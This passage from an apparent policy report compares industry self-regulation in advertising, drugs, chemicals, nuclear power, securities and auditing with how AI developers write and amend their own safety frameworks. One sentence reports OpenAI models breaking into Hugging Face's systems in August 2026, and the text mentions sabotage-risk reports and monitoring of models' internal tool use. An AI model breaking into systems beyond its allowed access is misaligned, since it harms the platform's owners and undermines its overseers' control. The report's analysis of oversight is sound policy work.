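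*Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, which covers policies on food and soft drinks, includes several studies in which companies that had signed a pledge advertised more unhealthy food than companies that hadn't. In Australia, signatories accounted for a greater share of the advertisements for unhealthy food on the main free channels than non-signatories did. A Mexican study found that signatories advertised more ultra-processed food to children, both in number and as a proportion.

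This doesn't show that pledges make companies worse, because the companies that sign may be the ones that sell the most snacks and sweets, and they would then dominate the figures with or without a pledge. The reviewers class these effects as unclear. To isolate a pledge's effect, a study would need to follow similar companies before and after some of them joined.

The drafters of a pledge can also tighten it. The American Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative adopted stricter nutrition criteria in 2020. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, note that earlier research found that heavily advertised products failed independent nutrition tests. The companies' own limits had allowed those products to be advertised, so better criteria were the right place to start.

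### Who judges medicines advertising in Britain and Sweden

Drug advertising has stricter rules because a misleading claim can lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong medicine. European Union law forbids companies to market drugs for uses that regulators have not approved (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016, *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*). Even so, Britain and Sweden left much of the supervision to the industry. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) covers both systems from 2004 to 2012.

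The pharmaceutical industry's trade associations write its marketing codes, the British one since 1958 and the Swedish one since 1969. In Britain, the association also set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce its code. When Zetterqvist and colleagues described it, a panel of four PMCPA officials made the first ruling, and an Appeal Board chaired by a lawyer heard appeals. Eight of the board's members represented the industry, and roughly as many were doctors, other health professionals or representatives of patients and the public. The trade association appointed them all, though it consulted professional bodies or the medicines regulator about those from outside the industry.

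In Sweden, a physician examines drug advertisements and rules on most complaints. Appeals go to a committee chaired by a lawyer, with six industry members, three members representing the public and two medical experts. The drug industry's trade association appoints both the physician and the committee, after consultation. Swedish law makes the state's Medical Products Agency responsible for enforcing the rules on drug marketing, but the agency has in effect delegated this task, according to *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden* (Zetterqvist and Mulinari, 2013).

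Both countries' appeal panels thus had a larger industry presence than the ASA Council, and the companies' association chose the judges. The panels still did not clear most advertisements.

| 2004–2012 | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
| Particularly serious cases | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from the industry | 26% | 28% |
| Complaints from health professionals | 40% | 7% |
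| Complaints from the state regulator | 0.8% | 11% |
| Cases from the body's own monitoring | 0.2% | 47% |
| Average yearly charges, 2009–2012 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

In each country the bodies found more than one breach a week, and about 60% of complaints led to a ruling against the company. On that measure they look much less lenient than the Australian alcohol board. But the comparison is loose, because drug companies must try to settle disputes with each other before complaining, which may remove the weaker cases. No outsiders reviewed the same complaints, so some rulings may still have been too lenient. In one Swedish case, the drug company Astellas sent doctors a letter promoting a bladder drug under the heading "Important information", which the code reserves for matters such as new side effects. The Medical Products Agency called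 this disguised promotion, but the committee disagreed on that point. Zetterqvist and colleagues say that the agency typically respects such decisions even when it disagrees.

### How breaches came to light

The table also shows that it matters who looks for breaches. Swedish companies had to send their printed and online promotions to the examiner, whose monitoring started 430 cases. The British code also called for regular monitoring, but this led to only two cases in nine years. British complaints came mostly from doctors, other individuals and rival companies, and current or former drug-company employees made 45 of them. Sweden had no complaints from employees, perhaps because Britain normally kept individual complainants' names confidential and Sweden did not.

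These counts do not measure what share of all drug promotion broke the rules. Swedish companies submitted 4,693 items in 2004 and 2,715 in 2012. If the number fell steadily, they submitted about 33,000 over the nine years, and a little over 1% of those led to a case through the examiner's monitoring. Defenders of the industry can fairly say that most items raised no case, but the examiner could drop minor cases without a report, and a salesperson's conversation with a doctor leaves nothing to submit.

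### Charges too small to deter

Medicines provide the clearest evidence that the penalties were weak, because companies kept breaking the codes after panels ruled against them. Seven companies, including Pfizer, Bayer and GlaxoSmithKline, each committed more than ten serious breaches. In Sweden, Bayer kept claiming that its impotence drug Levitra worked faster than the approved product information supported, even after three successive rulings. British panels found 38 breaches of promises that companies had made after earlier rulings.

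A British company that accepted a ruling paid about €3,600 for each point it lost, or about €13,200 if it appealed and failed. In Sweden the charge for a serious offence was about €15,800, and a company that broke an earlier promise could be charged up to about €52,500. These charges were meant to pay for running the system, as Zetterqvist and colleagues acknowledge, but the British ones did not cover that cost.

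American drug companies spent an estimated 9% of their sales revenue on promotion in 2010. If companies in Britain spent a similar share, they paid about €1 in charges for every €1,800 of promotion. In the United States, the government recovered nearly $10.5 billion through whistleblower lawsuits between January 2009 and September 2012, or about 0.8% of prescription drug sales. That is more than 150 times the share of sales that companies in Britain paid in charges. Some critics think even the American penalties were too low to stop profitable misconduct.

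The PMCPA regards publicity as its main sanction, and it advertised serious cases in the professional press. Over the nine years, British companies also faced 20 audits and three temporary suspensions from the trade association. Swedish bodies could order a company to publish a correction but never did. Drug companies depend on doctors' trust, so bad publicity may worry them more than a small charge, but it did not stop the repeat offenders.

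Zetterqvist and colleagues recommend more monitoring, more checks before publication, larger fines and more publicity. Monitoring would achieve little without the larger fines. Suppose a misleading claim earns a company €500,000 and the panel is certain to find it in breach on three points. The company would pay €10,800 at the British rate and keep €489,200. It would then have a financial incentive to repeat the claim, unless the publicity cost it the remaining €489,200.

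## Chemicals, nuclear power, securities and auditing under self-regulation

British and Swedish drug companies paid some money when they broke their codes, but the American chemical industry's main safety programme had no fines. In the programme's first decade, the industry never expelled a member for ignoring it. Nuclear operators, stockbrokers and auditors also policed themselves, but with stronger enforcement. All four industries can do far more harm than misleading advertisements can, and their histories are long enough to show what happened after the original schemes were tightened or replaced.

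### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the leak damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In October 1989 the trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

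The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. The codes specified practices but not results. A firm had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper could have counted. Each firm also judged its own compliance in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

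King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

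Firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began to improve faster. The industry's total weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could easily have presented as a success.

This comparison could mislead because members of the association differed from other firms before they joined. If firms joined because they expected trouble reducing their emissions, their slow improvement could not be attributed to the programme. King and Lenox therefore also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which in effect compares each firm with itself before and after it joins or leaves. In this analysis, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. The test was weak because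 firms whose membership never changed contribute nothing to it, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox were confident that the programme had not helped but cautious about saying that it had done harm.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, extended the data to 2001 and used a different method to account for which firms join. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey should not by itself change pollution in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants with owners like this end up no cleaner than others, the programme probably isn't making them cleaner.

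The method depends on the two plants operating independently. The programme would look better than it was if Dow copied a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, and worse if it moved dirty production there. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption, but these can't rule out every connection between plants.

They found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher at members' plants. The final paper, published in 2013 with a larger sample, estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average for all plants was falling by 4% a year. Neither team found a benefit, but the evidence of harm is less certain because the size of the estimated effect depends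 so much on the sample and the method.

The raw figures alone would give the opposite impression. Between 1990 and 2000, weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at others. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that dirty firms generally improve faster, with or without a code.

### What outside certification added

The industry did change the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care replied to critics that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 the association required members to have accredited outside auditors certify their systems, and to complete the first audits by the end of 2007. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his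 research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that the average effect of certification on pollution was indistinguishable from zero. The study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same years. Like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, it used instrumental variables to account for firms' choice to join. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

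A likely reason is that the standard was still undemanding, even though the auditors had become more independent. They certified that a firm had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but the firm did not have to reach any particular level of emissions.

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from accidents before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Using instruments again, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline. The true figure is uncertain because matching can't adjust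 for unrecorded differences between plants, and the first estimate relies on the instruments being sound. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

So the same two economists found fewer accidents but no less pollution. One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and makes the news, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. As in the earlier worked example, firms had more reason to be strict where they bore more of the harm.

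Responsible Care may also have given the chemical industry what it most wanted, which was protection from the damage one firm's accident does to the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this damage increased after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had formed Responsible Care. King and Lenox had pointed out that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by influencing public perception without reducing pollution.

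### Nuclear power: inspectors from other plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded that the utilities had acted out of self-interest, because an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

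INPO writes performance objectives for running a nuclear plant and sends teams to check whether each plant meets them. The teams include staff from other utilities, who know from their own work how a control room should be run. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other utilities, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses the plant puts at risk. James Ellis, who led INPO in 2010, listed tough language, numerical grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the things that kept utilities accountable.

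Managers may speak more openly to INPO's inspectors if the inspectors won't publish what they hear. But confidentiality also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how INPO rated it, and researchers from checking whether the ratings predict trouble.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can fine a utility or close its plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, who summarise his work, cite his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They add that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

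### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, shows how this arrangement worked when a utility did not want to listen. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the plant's history in a confidential letter to a director of its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

| Date | What happened |
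|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds clear evidence of declining performance and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO returns earlier than usual and gives the plant a 5, its lowest rating |
| June 1986 | The NRC criticises the plant's management in a review |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the rating to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports of operators sleeping on duty |
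| September 1987 | INPO finds many of the same problems and returns the rating to 5 |

INPO identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown, but its efforts in that time were not enough. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent a team back to check on progress. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, had required the company to share every INPO evaluation with it, so a bad rating could also have financial consequences. Pate found the managers defensive throughout. Even after the shutdown, the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

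The public regulator also knew something was wrong well before it acted. In June 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators and found that they had "a generally complacent attitude". The NRC's chairman met the chief executive in November, but the reactors ran for nearly five more months.

Six General Electric engineers, rather than either body's inspectors, exposed the sleeping. The company had hired them in late 1986 to work on the shifts and make the operators more professional. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when that failed they told the NRC. In the company's later interviews, staff described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. Inspectors on a scheduled visit were unlikely to see any of this, because operators had good reason to stay awake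 when they knew inspectors were present.

INPO was more effective after the shutdown. The company blamed the operators and moved existing managers into new jobs. Pate told its directors that the problem was in head office and that changes made under the recovery plan were unlikely to last. He asked the company to send his letter to the NRC, the insurer and the plant's co-owners. When Austin forwarded the letter, the company accepted that senior management was responsible and had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear operations. INPO was not the only cause of this change, since the plant was closed and the NRC had also rejected the company's earlier explanation.

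### Why the nuclear record can't settle INPO's effect

American reactors have run far more reliably since INPO began. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and by the early 2000s they produced around 90%. A plant that rarely breaks down is probably better managed, though output is only an indirect sign of safety.

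INPO's share of this improvement is unknown because there are no non-members to compare with its members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose to study chemicals partly to avoid this problem, since almost all firms in more concentrated industries typically join a scheme at the same time. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, plants improved their training, and utilities later closed some weaker reactors. In the 1990s, competition in electricity markets gave owners a new reason to keep plants running.

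Counting serious accidents doesn't help either. Suppose an industry has 100 reactors, each with a one in 2,000 chance of a serious accident each year. It would average one such accident every 20 years and have about a 37% chance of going 20 years without one. If a scheme like INPO halved the risk, that chance would rise to about 61%. Twenty years without a serious accident would therefore be only weak evidence that the scheme had worked.

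When the oil-spill commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission also noted that nuclear power is unusually compact, with 26 utilities and 66 sites at the time. INPO and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still work closely together, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

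### Securities: dealers who disciplined dealers

Stockbrokers have had a public supervisor longer than nuclear operators have. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers outside the stock exchanges to regulate themselves under SEC supervision, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD wrote rules for brokers and judged their compliance through committees drawn largely from member firms. It also owned the Nasdaq stock market, so it regulated the same dealers its business served.

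Nasdaq dealers, known as market makers, bought shares at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one and kept the difference. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks and found that for 70 of them dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. Without odd eighths, the smallest possible gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices was 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents, which could cost an investor an extra $125 on 1,000 shares bought and later sold.

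Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were tacitly colluding. After newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest stocks abruptly began using odd eighths, and the gaps narrowed. The Justice Department sued 24 firms, which settled in 1996.

The SEC's own report, published in August 1996, found that the NASD had known about the pricing convention and failed to investigate it properly, and that market makers had undue influence over its disciplinary process. Dealers harassed colleagues who offered better prices. The NASD pursued a group of small firms that used its automatic order system to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. Some of those firms may well have broken rules. The rules were strict enough as written, but the NASD enforced them hardest against the market makers' competitors.

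The SEC censured the NASD and required it to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years. The NASD gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its governing board, put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. Trading costs on Nasdaq fell in the following years. But the SEC had also introduced rules that made dealers display customers' better-priced orders, so it is unclear how much the reform of the NASD contributed.

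In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, the model for one of the AI proposals mentioned earlier. Outsiders hold most of the seats on its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry's representatives, with separate seats for small, mid-sized and large firms. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. It can also change those rules on its own initiative, remove FINRA's officers and, in extreme cases, withdraw its registration.

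Even with these powers, FINRA has had failures. A special committee of its board reported in 2009 that staff had failed to act on repeated warnings, beginning in 2003, that certificates of deposit sold by the Stanford group might be fraudulent. The SEC had also missed chances to stop the fraud, so a government agency might have done no better. The arbitration study described earlier found that firms gained an advantage under FINRA's procedures too.

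FINRA's combination of private status and public power is being challenged in court. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm that FINRA wanted to expel, argued that a private body could not have such power without more government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any official looked at the case. A supervised SRO may therefore be unable to expel members quickly, since it may have to wait for its supervisor's review. The court did not decide whether FINRA's structure as a whole is constitutional, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

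### Auditing: peer review and its replacement

Auditors check companies' accounts for investors, but the companies pay them. In the 1970s a series of corporate failures led members of Congress to propose tighter federal control of the profession. Its association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, responded in 1977 with a peer review programme for firms that audited public companies. Every three years, another audit firm examined each firm's quality controls and a sample of its work, then published its opinion. Firms normally chose their own reviewers. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of people from outside the profession, monitored the programme.

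The profession funded this board and could therefore limit what it did. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to carry out special reviews of audit firms' compliance with independence rules, but the accountants' association refused to pay for them. The Gujarat experiment could not measure this risk of collective industry funding.

Peer review lost its remaining credibility when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Deloitte had just reviewed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and given it a clean report. In July 2002, after another huge accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

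The PCAOB took over setting standards for the auditors of public companies and inspecting their work. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two members may be certified accountants. The board's money comes from compulsory fees, mainly on public companies. Its own staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years.

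Peer review still had some value. In *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005), Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found that audit firms gained clients after clean review opinions and lost them after critical ones. Clients would have had little reason to react if reviewers had handed out opinions at random or praised everyone. The result shows that peer review could distinguish between firms on average, but not that reviewers would expose serious failures at a large firm that might later review them.

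*Auditing the auditors* (2010), by Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, examined the PCAOB inspections that replaced peer review and found no sign that clients treated the PCAOB's reports as a useful signal of audit quality. The reports' format may explain much of this. A peer reviewer gave an overall opinion of the firm, while the PCAOB lists faults in particular audits without an overall grade. By law, it also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The PCAOB was more independent than the peer reviewers, but investors learned less from its reports about which firms were good.

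Inspections can improve audits even if they don't help clients choose between auditors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments did not allow it. Those open to inspection reported more problems at their clients. Because governments decided on access, this comparison avoids some of the difficulty of studying firms that volunteer, but the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways.

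In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not qualify for that kind of bill, and the final law left the PCAOB in place. The board was still inspecting auditors at the start of 2026.

### What the better outcomes had in common

Self-regulation worked best where a body outside the industry could punish defiance. INPO could only complain about Peach Bottom, but the NRC could close it, and the SEC could make the NASD rebuild its disciplinary system. The chemical industry association had no such authority behind its codes. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, lists outside pressure, impartial compliance checks and a forum for revising the rules among the features of more effective programmes.

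It also helped if the judges examined the work itself. INPO's teams watched nuclear operators at work, and peer reviewers in auditing read audit files, whereas chemical firms first reported on themselves and later hired auditors to certify their management systems. The findings also had to reach someone with a reason to respond, such as another utility's chief executive, an insurer or a client choosing an auditor. Nuclear operators had another advantage because there were few of them and each knew that an accident at another company's plant could ruin its own business.

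Four cases can't prove that these conditions produce good results. Nuclear power had nearly all of them, so we can't tell from its history which ones mattered, and its success is partly inferred from safety improvements that might have happened anyway. Most of the reforms followed a disaster or a scandal, when firms were likely to be more careful for a while under any system. There are also counterexamples. Chemical companies brought in outside auditors with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, and the SEC had supervised the NASD for more than 50 years when two professors noticed that dealers were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar.

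## Who writes AI safety standards now

Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework, whereas the brewing, drug and advertising industries each wrote shared codes. California and New York have since attached legal duties to the developers' frameworks, and several groups are drafting standards meant for the whole AI industry.

### Frameworks that one company writes

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. In its framework, for example, Anthropic promises that if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company will use filters to block dangerous requests, check users who are exempt from the filters, and protect the model against theft.

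Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted one.

AI companies decide internally what their safety frameworks contain. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, but the policy gives the trustees no veto over changes. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of employees reviews proposed changes and advises the company's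 leaders, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the company's safety plans.

None of the three needs a regulator's approval to amend its framework. Anthropic also does not have to consult the public, unlike Australian telecoms firms, which must consult consumer representatives. It promises only to publish any new version by the day that version takes effect.

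This freedom lets a company tighten its rules quickly. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. It also promised tougher safeguards during training. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

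The company has the same freedom over the staff behind the framework. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays a Financial Times report that, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. Senior staff in separate teams took over parts of its work, such as the work on biological and cyber risks.

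### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic wrote that its first policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The pledge had always been weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, but that Anthropic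 let people believe the pause was binding.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied if adequate safeguards were not ready, with an exception for unsafe rivals | Delay promised only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
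| Model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold; the next one is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | An overall Risk Report every three to six months, plus a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear results persuaded few people. The federal government had also shown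 little interest in safety rules.

One company might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. The research institute RAND says its highest level of protection against theft is "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

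Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether a pause would make the world less safe depends on how much riskier the rivals would become. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that Anthropic adds 1 to the total risk and two less careful rivals add 2 each, for a total of 5. If Anthropic paused, the total would fall to 4. The rivals might then gain its customers and researchers and move faster, but they would have to average more than 2.5 each, an increase of over a quarter, before the pause did more harm than good. Nobody has measured this effect. Any developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, so all of them could use the argument at once to justify continuing.

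Critics objected mostly to what replaced the pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable. But thezvi preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly rather than break its promise.

Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing warning to governments, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies the release would get less attention. They add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on what its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases its most capable models.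 They fear other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably after studying it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they doubted it would ever have paused. Their view is reasonable if the old pledge was empty, but in that case the public had relied for more than two years on a promise that meant little.

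### When the rules change

The timing of an amendment can matter as much as the reasons for it. In its record of changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that on 10 February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had partly covered the gap by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

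Anthropic had loosened its own rules twice before. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and the next version of its rules allowed six months. The company explained the change by saying that rushed testing would be worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to no longer require stopping sophisticated insiders.

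Each of these changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed all of them. But the brewers also deleted a rule that their advertisements often broke. A company that writes its own standard can change a requirement just as it becomes hard to meet, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or weakened the standard.

Some amendments have gone the other way. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the trustees to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and required their approval of the reviewers.

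Anthropic has also slowed down without a rule requiring it. In November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. Version 3.1 had already made clear that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. The delay is evidence that a developer can hold back without a binding pledge, but rivals and governments can't count on the company to do it again.

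### Laws that rely on the company's own document

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned the safety framework from a custom into a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how the company identifies catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

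The company still decides what to promise. Suppose one company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and another promises to do so "where appropriate". If both skip the test, the first has probably broken the law and the second may not have. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording. The $1 million penalty also may not matter much, since it is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

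SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a company to pause. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not need permission. An amendment like version 3.0 would therefore be lawful as long as the company published and explained it. Under a self-regulatory organisation supervised by a government agency, such as FINRA, the agency could have refused the amendment.

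New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Companies can also choose which of their promises go into the legal document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and covers its statutory duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A developer could put its most ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and only modest ones in the framework the law requires. SB 53 limits this somewhat, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

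Developers began influencing these laws before anyone drafted a bill. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or shape legislation, and Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators thus adopted the form of the companies' documents and let the companies decide most of the content.

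### The Frontier Model Forum and the European code

Developers also write guidance together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum, which its members fund, publishes reports on subjects such as how to test models and what a safety framework should contain, but it doesn't enforce them. Three of its founders are now planning the separate standards body mentioned earlier.

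Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, found that documents from the Forum and similar groups, though voluntary, often function much like formal standards. These groups move faster than traditional standards bodies and work more closely with developers.

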